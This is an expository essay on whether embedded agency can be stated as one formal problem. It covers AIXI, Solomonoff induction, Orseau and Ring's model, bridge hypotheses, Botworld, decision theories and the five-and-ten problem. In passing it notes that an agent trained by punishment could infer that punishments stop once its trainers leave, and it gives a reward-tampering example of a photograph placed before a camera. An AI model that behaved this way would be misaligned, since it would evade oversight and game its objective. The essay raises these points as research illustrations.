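# Whether embedded agency can be stated as a single formal problem

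## An agent inside its world, and what a formal problem statement needs

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on. People, animals and robots are all embedded, since each is a small physical part of its surroundings and whatever it thinks with obeys the same laws as everything else. The mathematical theory of rational choice mostly describes an agent that is outside its environment. This agent takes in information through one fixed channel, acts through another, and does its thinking where the environment cannot affect it. Such an agent is usually called dualistic, after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

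Ignoring the difference often does no harm. A chess program, for example, loses nothing by treating the board as a separate world. But the exact theory of ideal behaviour for dualistic agents has no agreed counterpart for embedded ones. Researchers disagree about whether this gap reflects one well-posed mathematical problem that nobody has yet stated properly, or several separate confusions with a common source.

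### Alexei and Emmy

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, drew the contrast with two cartoon figures in a 2018 post, *Embedded Agents*, which they expanded into a paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019). One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing and work out what any sequence of presses would do in each, so he is uncertain only about which game it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain.

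Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Four features set her apart from Alexei:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels. Alexei can compare the results of different inputs to a function. Emmy's choice is one more fact about the world, and only one of her possible actions ever happens, so it is unclear what "the result of the other action" refers to.
- She is smaller than her environment. She cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, let alone the large collection that standard Bayesian reasoning starts from.
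- She can reason about herself and improve herself. She then needs some ground for confidence that the improved Emmy will still want what she wants now.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as the environment. Parts can break or work at cross purposes, and a subroutine that she sets going for some small task may turn out to pursue a goal of its own.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the items on the list as separate. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world much bigger than Emmy may also contain copies of her, which undermines the idea of an output channel because her decision then occurs in more than one place. Partly because of these connections, they present the open questions as subproblems of a single concept.

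The two main theories of rational choice also disagree about how an agent should act when it has a copy. Causal decision theory rates an act by its effects, while evidential decision theory rates it by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two identical AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent should defect on the causal view, because its choice has no effect on its twin, but cooperate on the evidential view, because its own cooperation would be evidence that its twin cooperates too. This question doesn't arise for Alexei, because his game contains no copy of him.

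### Two problems with exact statements

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considers what would remain of artificial intelligence if computing power were unlimited. Perfect chess would become trivial, because the rules define perfect play and a long enough search would find it. Driving a car or surviving in nature would stay hard, because even defining those tasks is a challenge. A formal problem statement provides the missing definition. It specifies the objects involved and what counts as a solution in mathematical terms, before any solution is known.

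There are two formal problem statements for dualistic agents. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, puts both into the same form: a class of environments, a score for an agent in each environment, and a weighting of the environments.

One is a problem of prediction and goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964. An environment is any Turing machine $M$ (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that prints bits one after another. An agent $A$ is a function that reads the bits so far and returns a probability $A_t$ that the next bit, $M_t$, will be 1. Its score in environment $M$ is

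$$S_M(A) = \sum_t \big[ M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t) \big].$$

An agent that gave a 1 the probability 0.9 scores about −0.1 on that bit if the 1 appears and about −2.3 if it does not, so confident mistakes are expensive. A single environment would be a poor test of learning, since an agent could simply have the answer built in. The full score therefore runs over all machines and gives simple ones more weight:

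$$SI(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M \rangle}\, S_M(A).$$

Here $\langle M \rangle$ is the number of bits it takes to specify $M$ to a fixed universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Solomonoff's problem is to find agents with a high $SI$. (Soares concedes that the sum may not converge, but it still serves for comparing agents.)

This statement leaves open how to predict. The solution, Solomonoff induction, is an ideal prediction method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. It starts with all the machines and their weights, eliminates those whose output contradicts the bits seen so far, and predicts the next bit according to the remaining weight on 0 and on 1. Solomonoff proved that if the bits come from a computable probability distribution $\mu$, the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over all time, is at most $\frac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$,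 up to an additive constant. Here $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 350 however long the sequence runs, so the errors must approach zero.

Hutter added actions, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which appeared in 2000. In his problem the agent sends the environment an action in each cycle and gets back an observation and a numerical reward. If $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that agent $A$ collects in environment $M$, the overall measure is

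$$LH(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M \rangle}\, R_M(A),$$

where the sum covers the environments whose total reward always stays between 0 and 1. The letters stand for Shane Legg and Hutter, who proposed it in 2007 as a universal measure of intelligence.

The agent that solves this problem is AIXI, Hutter's ideal dualistic agent, which plans for maximum reward using a Solomonoff-style mixture of environments. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, fits AIXI's rule for choosing an action into one line, which is easier to read as two. Let $e_i$ stand for the percept of cycle $i$, meaning the observation $o_i$ together with the reward $r_i$. Each sequence of percepts gets a weight $W$ that depends on the actions:

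$$W(e_1 \dots e_m;\, a_1 \dots a_m) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In cycle $k$, AIXI then takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big( \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big)\, W(e_1 \dots e_m;\, a_1 \dots a_m).$$

It is easiest to begin with the weight and then read the second line from right to left:

- $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U(q, a_1 \dots a_m)$ is what the universal machine $U$ outputs when it runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The sum in $W$ admits only programs whose output matches the percepts. Everything before cycle $k$ has already happened, so a program that contradicts the record drops out. This is where the learning takes place.
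- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a surviving program, with $\ell(q)$ its length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth.
- $\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last one, $m$.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each of these sums averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point, in order of time. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that here a weighted average replaces the opponent's best reply.
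- $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action that comes out best.

The dualism is in the expression $U(q, a_1 \dots a_m)$. The environment program $q$ takes actions as inputs, and AIXI can evaluate any sequence of them, even ones it will never carry out, because $q$ does not determine what AIXI does. Hutter depicts the set-up as two Turing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has private work tapes that the other cannot access. The shared tapes correspond to Alexei's controller and screen, and the agent's private tapes correspond to the inside of his head.

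Presenting the formal problem first and the solution second partly rewrites the history. As Soares points out, Solomonoff originally posed his problem by describing the idealized solution, and Hutter did the same with AIXI. The Legg–Hutter measure came seven years after AIXI, the agent that maximizes it. By 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described the theory as starting from a formal definition of intelligence and deriving the agent from it. A theory of embedded agents could also begin as a proposed agent, with the problem it solves stated only later. That order would not count against the theory, provided someone can extract the problem from the proposed agent.

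### A grain of truth

Both solutions learn by Bayesian updating, which has a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent considers just two environments. Environment A prints a 1 with probability 3/4, environment B prints a 1 with probability 1/4, and the agent starts by considering them equally likely. Every 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by three, and every 0 divides them by three, so after any sequence the odds are $3^d$ to 1, where $d$ is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. If A is the true environment, twenty bits will contain about fifteen 1s, and the agent will have learned the truth, with odds of nearly 60,000 to 1 in favour of A.

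If the true environment is a fair coin, which the agent does not consider, the difference $d$ wanders at random. After 10,000 tosses it will typically be around 100 in one direction or the other, and the agent will be all but certain of a false hypothesis. Later $d$ crosses zero and the agent becomes just as certain of the other false hypothesis, and these swings never stop. The right forecast is always 1/2, yet the agent's forecast is close to 3/4 or 1/4 nearly all the time.

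The missing condition is a grain of truth, which means that one of the hypotheses the agent considers must be the true world, including the agents in it. Machine learning researchers call this realizability. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 that shows why the condition matters. In the form that Meulemans and colleagues use, if an agent gives positive probability to every hypothesis in a countable class, and the truth belongs to that class, then with probability one the agent will end up predicting the whole future correctly.

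An agent's predictions can still have some guarantees when its prior lacks a grain of truth. In the example, the agent's mixture gives any sequence at least half the probability that A or B gives it, so its total logarithmic score never falls more than 0.7 behind the better of the two. AIXI's predictions have a similar guarantee relative to every computable predictor. But an agent's purpose is to act, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

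The assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses seems mild for a dualistic agent, since AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but it can fail when the world contains something like AIXI. The hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a computer can at least approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than that. In 2009, Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, meaning that a computer could reach them by revising its guesses, without ever knowing that it had finished. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI in general is not even limit-computable, although a version that settles for nearly the best expected reward is. So if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment can lie outside the first AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures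 in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also treat a history that includes AIXI's own actions as the output of a process outside the hypothesis class.

Being computable does not help an agent whose method requires it to be bigger than its world. Soares argues this using a restricted Solomonoff inductor that considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. To work through them all, the inductor itself has to run for more than $t$ steps per turn, and so does any world that contains it. The inductor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. Demski and Garrabrant similarly object to AIXI because it defines rationality in terms of an agent far larger than its environment, not because it is an idealization that nobody can run.

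The condition is also demanding in game theory, where Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the term in 1993. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that each player's beliefs must give some probability to the other players' optimal strategies, which in turn depend on their beliefs about the first player. Despite this circularity, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class of environments that contains its own ideal Bayesian agents.

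### Four tests and three possible answers

Solomonoff's and Hutter's problems suggest what to ask of any candidate statement for embedded agents:

1. Are its objects defined?
2. Does it fix what counts as success?
3. Does a solution exist?
4. Which of the four features of embeddedness does it cover?

These are working tests for comparing the candidates, not a standard that the field has adopted. Hutter's problem shows how they apply. Its environments and agents are precise mathematical objects, $LH$ measures success, and AIXI is a solution, apart from what Soares calls "a few minor quibbles" such as the arbitrary choice of a last cycle. But the problem covers none of the four features. A prose description of Emmy covers all four but defines no mathematical objects. Most serious attempts fall in between and cover the features to varying degrees.

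"Well-posed" has an older, stricter sense. In the early twentieth century the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, with the equations of physics in mind, required that a solution exist, be unique, and change only slightly when the data change slightly. The four tests require only existence, because even the dualistic problem lacks this stability and it would be odd to hold the embedded problem to a higher standard. AIXI's behavior depends on the choice of universal machine, and Leike and Hutter found choices that make it perform badly. With such a "dogmatic" machine, AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy earns a tolerable reward, AIXI keeps following it and never discovers that it could do better.

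The attempts made since 2012 could support any of three answers. Embedded agency may be one problem, in which case some single statement covers all four features and a solution to it would settle them together. It may instead be several problems with one cause, the removal of the boundary between agent and world. Each problem would then need its own statement, and solving one would leave the others open. Or the features may form a loose family, with nothing in common except that the dualistic model leaves them out. Nonlinear equations are such a family, united only by not being linear, and nobody expects one method to solve them all. A common cause and a loose family can be hard to tell apart, since both leave a list of separate problems. The best evidence for a common cause would be a mathematical tool that was built to handle one feature and turns out to handle another.

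## 2012 to 2015: the first attempts to write the problem down

In the early 2010s, researchers usually called this subject naturalized induction. They wanted a method of prediction for a reasoner whose own computations are physical processes in the world it predicts. The earliest attempt was the most radical. Most researchers tried to keep the form of Solomonoff's and Hutter's problems (a class of environments, a score and a weighting) while moving the agent inside the environment.

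### An agent made of bits

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the barrier between agent and environment in two stages. They started with an agent that can rewrite itself: at each step, its program, or policy, outputs an action and a new policy for the next step. In the first stage, space embedding, they put the agent's code and memory where the environment can change them. The agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it gets. For example, humans might improve the agent's code, or an accident might erase it. This already rules out an agent that does as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that gives no reward to an agent with that code and full reward to all others.

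A space-embedded agent still thinks for free, because an outside machine of unlimited power runs its code. The second stage, space-time embedding, removes that machine and leaves the environment to compute the agent. The best agent is then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

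- $\pi_1$ is the string of bits that the programmers put into the world at the start. It can have at most $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\pi_t$ is whatever those bits have become by step $t$.
- $\rho$ is the universe, or our beliefs about it. It gives the probability of each next state of the bits.
- $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1.

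AIXI's formula has a maximum in every cycle because AIXI chooses an action in every cycle, whereas Orseau and Ring's formula has only one, at the beginning. Everything the agent later "decides" is already part of $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring accept that the only real choice belongs to whoever writes $\pi_1$.

"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012) models the environment as a Turing machine with several work tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes that tape like any other. Another example in the paper uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best starting patch may need machinery for avoiding them. Once the patch interacts with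 its surroundings, the boundary between them may disappear. After that, $\pi_t$, the agent at time $t$, is just the region of the world that the utility function scores.

This 2012 statement does surprisingly well on the four tests. Its objects are defined once someone supplies $\rho$, $u$ and the weights, and $V$ defines success. A solution trivially exists because there are finitely many strings of at most $\tilde l$ bits and $V$ is bounded, so some string scores highest. The agent has no fixed channels, starts out small, can change itself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else, so it has all four features of embeddedness. But passing these tests is not enough to make embedded agency one well-posed problem.

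The equation gives almost no help in finding the best string. Orseau and Ring suggest treating $\rho$ as a universal prior adjusted for everything we know about the world, but they admit that "we greatly lack insight into" it. Soares objected that a problem which takes this distribution as given does little to explain how an agent should arrive at one. Orseau and Ring treat self-reference in a similar way. An embedded agent changes the world by working out the consequences of its actions, which seems to call for a theory of agents that reason about their own reasoning. Orseau and Ring avoid the issue by scoring every program and picking the best, which will handle self-reference as well as it needs to, but they leave open how to find that program. When Benja Fallenstein and Soares tried to build self-modifying agents on this model using formal logic, they ran into the problem of self-reference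 again. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), one naive approach allowed an agent to put off an important task forever.

Wyeth and Hutter wrote in 2025 that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubted that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. That seems right, since Solomonoff's statement led directly to a method of prediction, whereas this one leads to a search through all short programs with no way of scoring them.

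### The anvil problem

Other researchers started from what goes wrong with AIXI. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, presented the case as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, drawing on arguments by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. All of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce its next percept, so none of them describes a world that carries on without AIXI. AIXI also takes for granted that its future actions will come from its own calculation, working on intact memories. It therefore cannot represent the possibility that a falling anvil might end that calculation, and it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. (AIXI itself is uncomputable and has no head. The worry is about physical approximations such as AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per turn.)

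Xia proposes several repairs. One is to give the agent a sensor that scans the agent's transistors. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn to predict the sensor's readings without ever treating its reasoning as dependent on the transistors. Another is to have humans punish the agent a little whenever it approaches a cliff. But this teaches the agent what its trainers consider dangerous, so it learns nothing about hazards they overlook. It may also work out, correctly, that the punishments will stop when the trainers are gone.

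A more direct repair is to add death to the hypotheses, either as a special symbol or by allowing programs that halt. Bensinger replies that the simplicity weights would still make death seem very implausible to the agent. For any program that reproduces the agent's whole history and then halts when the anvil lands, some shorter program reproduces the same history and keeps going, because it needs no special rule for an event that has never occurred. The agent will favour the shorter program. Even after several injuries, it would expect another injury rather than death.

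This reply is strong for an agent with no relevant experience, but the agent could get some. One reader of Bensinger's essay imagined AIXI running on several machines in different cities that share their data. It could destroy one machine, find that it no longer sees or does anything in that city, and generalize from this. Engineers could also tamper harmlessly with a single machine's hardware. A version of AIXI that recalculates what it would have done could compare the result with what its body did, and learn that physical interference changes its actions. It would then have reason to avoid anvils, although it still would not represent itself as a physical object. Other readers pointed out that small children also need supervision around lethal objects. So the anvil problem is more convincing as a claim about what AIXI can represent than as a prediction of what it would do.

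### Bridge hypotheses

AIXI looks for the simplest program that would produce its data. Bensinger wanted an agent that looks for the simplest lawful universe in which its data are likely to turn up somewhere. A hypothesis then needs both a description of the physical world and a bridge hypothesis, which links states of that world to the agent's experiences. AIXI has only a fixed bridge, since it always identifies its percepts with the output of the environment program.

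*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an earlier essay in the same series, illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai sees four colours at a time, for example cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. It believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the four colours show its neighbours to the south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

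- Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Cyan means black, yellow means white and magenta means grey. The physics is messy, with one rule for tiles that swap shades and another for black tiles that turn white, and each rule has its own exception.
- Hypothesis B adds an exception to the bridge: a grey tile to the north looks cyan. The physics then needs only one rule, which is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades.

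The two hypotheses predict different futures, and Cai's choice between them depends on how much it penalizes complexity in the bridge relative to complexity in the physics. An agent that penalizes bridge complexity too little could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom linked to some complicated experience. If the penalty is too large, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations.

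Nobody in this period found the right exchange rate. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", partly because a scheme that suits one brain might fail once that brain has a larger visual cortex. (In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* offered a formal alternative.) As a candidate statement of the problem, the bridge hypothesis proposal fails the first test because it defines neither the set of possible bridges nor a prior over them. Bensinger has Xia make much the same complaint and concedes that it is reasonable. The proposal does contribute the requirement that an agent without a fixed input channel have some account of which physical events count as its observations.

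### A small world to experiment in

Soares and Fallenstein took a more concrete approach with *Botworld* (2014), a toy universe that runs on an ordinary computer. The universe is a grid of squares containing robots and items. Each robot carries a small computer whose processor and memory are also objects in the world. Robots can move items around, read each other's memory, break each other into parts and build new robots with programs of their choice. A player writes the program for a starting robot and scores points for the valuable items that end up in a home square.

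In such a world, it is easy to state decision problems that a dualistic agent gets wrong. Suppose that an inspector pays a robot only if its memory contains the shortest program that does nothing. A robot running AIXI*tl* could find that program and imitate it by doing nothing, but its memory would still contain AIXI*tl*, so it would not be paid. Connecting the robot's output to its own source code could fix this, but *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* points out that the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. One reader answered that it would still be AIXI*tl* on the first step, though it would falsely believe that its output does not affect its code.

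Botworld passes the first test better than anything else from these years, because its objects are running code. It also includes all four features of embeddedness, at least in miniature. But it defines success only for one game at a time, and a player who knows the game can program the solution into the robot. Because it lacks a weighting over many environments like Solomonoff's, Botworld can be used to try out proposed agents but does not state the problem they should solve.

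### Soares's two problems

In a January 2015 report, Soares asked what it would take to state embedded agency formally, as Solomonoff and Hutter had stated their problems. The report was the fifth of six on MIRI's research agenda, according to MIRI's *New report*. It treats prediction and action separately, as the dualistic theory does.

The naturalized induction problem is to define a score, like Solomonoff's $SI$, for how well an algorithm predicts the universe that contains it. Soares finds that all three ingredients needed for this definition are missing.

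1. *The environments.* It would be odd to score an algorithm on all Turing machines, since almost none of them contain it. The natural class is the machines that embed the algorithm, but nobody has a good definition of "embed". The class should also contain the real universe. Current physics looks computable to any finite precision, but earlier scientists thought the world was Newtonian, and an ideal reasoner should be able to cope with surprises of that kind.
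2. *The score.* A dualistic predictor can only predict. An embedded one can build new sensors, or change its surroundings so that they become easier to predict. It is unclear whether it should get credit for either. The environment can also alter the agent's internals, so the thing that receives the score may change over time.
3. *The weighting.* Simple universes should count for more, but this requires a measure of simplicity for possible realities, whatever those turn out to be.

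The naturalized interaction problem adds goals, and Soares uses a game called Heating Up to show why Hutter's version does not carry over to it. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking it requires a very long computation, which produces heat, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat. In Hutter's problem an agent is a function from observations to actions, so two programs that always output the same actions are the same agent. In this game one of them might win ten prizes and the other none because it runs hotter, a difference that no environment in the Legg–Hutter sum can represent.

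A reader suggested letting the agent sense its own temperature. Soares answered that the missing channel is the one from the agent's computation to the world. With such a channel, an agent that scores well on Hutter's problem might succeed at the game, but a good score does not guarantee this. AIXI*tl* would almost certainly fail, because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps.

The game also leaves open what the agent could have done. Hutter's environment programs accept any sequence of actions, but a deterministic world containing a deterministic agent produces only one sequence. A score that compares the agent's options requires a definition of those options, and Soares had none.

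Soares argues that reward is the wrong thing to measure even with clean channels. An agent rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces may well score highly by putting a photograph in front of the lens. Scoring what actually happens requires finding the goal inside a model of the world, which Soares calls ontology identification. His example is an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. A Turing machine that simulates the universe has no labels on its atoms, and if the simulation uses quantum mechanics, it may contain nothing that matches the definition exactly. The same reader proposed making the reward some function of everything the agent has seen and done. Soares replied that a function that rewarded real diamond would have to build a world-model from the agent's percepts, predict its behaviour and locate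 the diamond, which is most of the work of building a general AI.

Soares's two problems mostly fail the four tests. They define no class of environments and no score, so it makes no sense to ask whether a solution exists. They cover the missing channels and the agent's small size well, and touch on its physical make-up through the heat it gives off. Self-improvement appears only indirectly. Soares wrote that once the weighting and the counterfactuals were settled, the agent would only have to pick the action with the best side effects, and would then face the problem of reasoning about a successor smarter than itself.

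The need for two problems is weak evidence at best that embedded agency is not one problem. Soares took the division from the dualistic theory, and he expected the interaction problem, once properly stated, to characterize fully what an agent faces when it pursues goals from inside a universe. The better evidence for several problems is that the blanks look so different. Someone who had a definition of "embed" would still not know how to find diamond in a quantum-mechanical model.

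### Choosing when actions are also evidence

One blank in Soares's report, the question of what would happen if the agent acted differently, already had two rival answers in philosophy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, adapted both to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. In their model the world has a hidden state $s$ that can influence the agent's action $a$ as well as its percept $e$. The two theories then differ in one factor:

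$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a) \quad \text{(evidential)}, \qquad P(e \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s) \quad \text{(causal)}.$$

The evidential agent treats its action as a clue to the hidden state, and the causal agent does not.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. The evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. The causal agent keeps the chance of a full box at one half whichever choice it considers, so it expects $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking both, and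 takes both.

With repeated choices, evidential theory splits again, depending on whether an agent treats only its next action as evidence or its whole future policy. Everitt and colleagues show the difference with an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later meet a kitten. An agent that conditions on its policy notes that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of good health and skips the doctor, while one that conditions only on its next action sees the doctor. Causal theory does not split this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action.

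This attempt defines its objects, and optimal policies exist because the agent has a finite lifetime and can work backwards from its last step. It falls short on the second test, because it offers three definitions of success and each does badly on some problem. The causal agent loses money in Newcomb's problem, and both evidential agents refuse to pet a kitten even though petting it is pleasant and does no harm. The causal agent's choice also depends on how the modeller describes the world. If the modeller treats the contents of the closed box as chance rather than as part of the hidden state, the observable probabilities all stay the same, but the causal agent takes one box. Everitt and colleagues knew of no general rule for deciding which way to treat such uncertainty.

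The model covers only part of the first feature of embeddedness. Actions can be evidence about the world, but they still come labelled as actions, and the agent receives an accurate model of its environment from the start. That model must also give every action a positive probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic, because otherwise the agent could not condition on actions it will never take. The authors acknowledge that their agents are not fully part of the world, since the agents do not model the environment as containing themselves. When such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with the same source code, the two choices must logically match, but a causal graph cannot represent that link.

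## 2013 to 2016: self-reference in choosing and in trusting a successor

Everitt and colleagues kept their formulas well defined by giving every action a positive probability. An agent that can read its own program may not be able to do this, because it may work out in advance which action it will take. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at MIRI studied two failures caused by self-reference. In one, an agent compares two options and picks the worse one. In the other, an agent deciding whether to trust a successor finds that it can't. Both failures arise from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, so they could be a single difficulty.

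### Löb's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence that asserts its own unprovability and showed that a sufficiently strong theory can neither prove nor refute it. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, trace Löb's theorem to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb answered in 1955 that such sentences are always provable.

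Let $T$ be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write $\vdash P$ for the fact that $T$ proves $P$, and $\Box P$ for the sentence in $T$'s own language that expresses this fact. Löb's theorem is then:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

Anyone who relies on $T$ believes that its theorems are true, and so accepts "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$" for every $P$. But $T$ can prove this statement only when it already proves $P$. For example, if $P$ is "0 = 1", the statement is equivalent to the claim that $T$ is consistent. A consistent theory does not prove "0 = 1", so it cannot prove its own consistency.

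The proof uses three facts about provability: (a) if $\vdash P$ then $\vdash \Box P$; (b) $\vdash \Box(P \to Q) \to (\Box P \to \Box Q)$; and (c) $\vdash \Box P \to \Box\Box P$. Assume $\vdash \Box P \to P$.

1. Gödel's method of self-reference provides a sentence $S$ with $\vdash S \leftrightarrow (\Box S \to P)$.
2. Applying (a) and (b) to the left-to-right half gives $\vdash \Box S \to (\Box\Box S \to \Box P)$.
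3. By (c), $\Box S$ already implies $\Box\Box S$, so $\vdash \Box S \to \Box P$.
4. The assumption then gives $\vdash \Box S \to P$.
5. This is what $S$ is equivalent to, so $\vdash S$, and by (a) $\vdash \Box S$.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give $\vdash P$.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The five-and-ten problem, which goes back to work by Fallenstein in 2013, is to explain how an agent that can reason about itself reliably takes the $10. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant work through, the agent A and the universe U are short programs that can refer to each other's source code:

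```
A:  spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form
      "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
      where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if one turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5
```

The universe pays out whichever bill the agent takes. If the search is long enough, A takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better and so take the $10. To see why, let $P$ be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

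1. Suppose $T$ proves $P$. A's search finds the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5. U then returns 5 as well.
2. The first half of $P$ is therefore true. The second half is also true, because A is not 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. This argument needs nothing beyond the source code of the two programs, so $T$ can prove it too: $\vdash \Box P \to P$.
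4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $P$. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Strictly, the box has to mean "has a proof that A's search would reach", which requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. $T$ has not proved anything false, because a logical "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and A never takes the $10. "If A takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, and so is "if A takes the $10, it gets $1 million." A goes wrong by relying on a logical "if" when it needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. A longer search doesn't help, because it can only make A more likely to find the proof.

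The example may look rigged, because A takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider a more even-handed agent, which accepts the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions and takes the action that has the higher payoff according to that proof. If it tries short proofs first, it gets the $10 in this universe, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly grow as the universe becomes harder to predict. If U is replaced by an equivalent but much more complicated program, the shortest proof will be a spurious one that bypasses the complications.

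Agents that use probabilities rather than proofs have a related problem. Such an agent would normally rate the $10 by the probability of each payoff given that it takes the $10. If it already knows that it will take the $5, the calculation breaks down:

$$P(U = 10 \mid A = 10) = \frac{P(U = 10 \text{ and } A = 10)}{P(A = 10)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code must be certain of its output, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and what its program outputs is a logical truth.

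The fraction becomes well defined if the agent is slightly unsure of what it will do, as it should be, since it can't be certain that its hardware works. But this does not make the fraction sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent reasons that if it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, which would have bad consequences, so it goes left. If that is its only reason, something is wrong, because it has learned nothing about where the paths lead.

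Another repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at moments it cannot predict. Over many similar games, it will then learn what the actions do when nobody expects them, which may differ from what they do when others can predict them. Suppose the agent is applying for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. A one-off theft tried this way might go well because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a policy of stealing would cost the agent the job.

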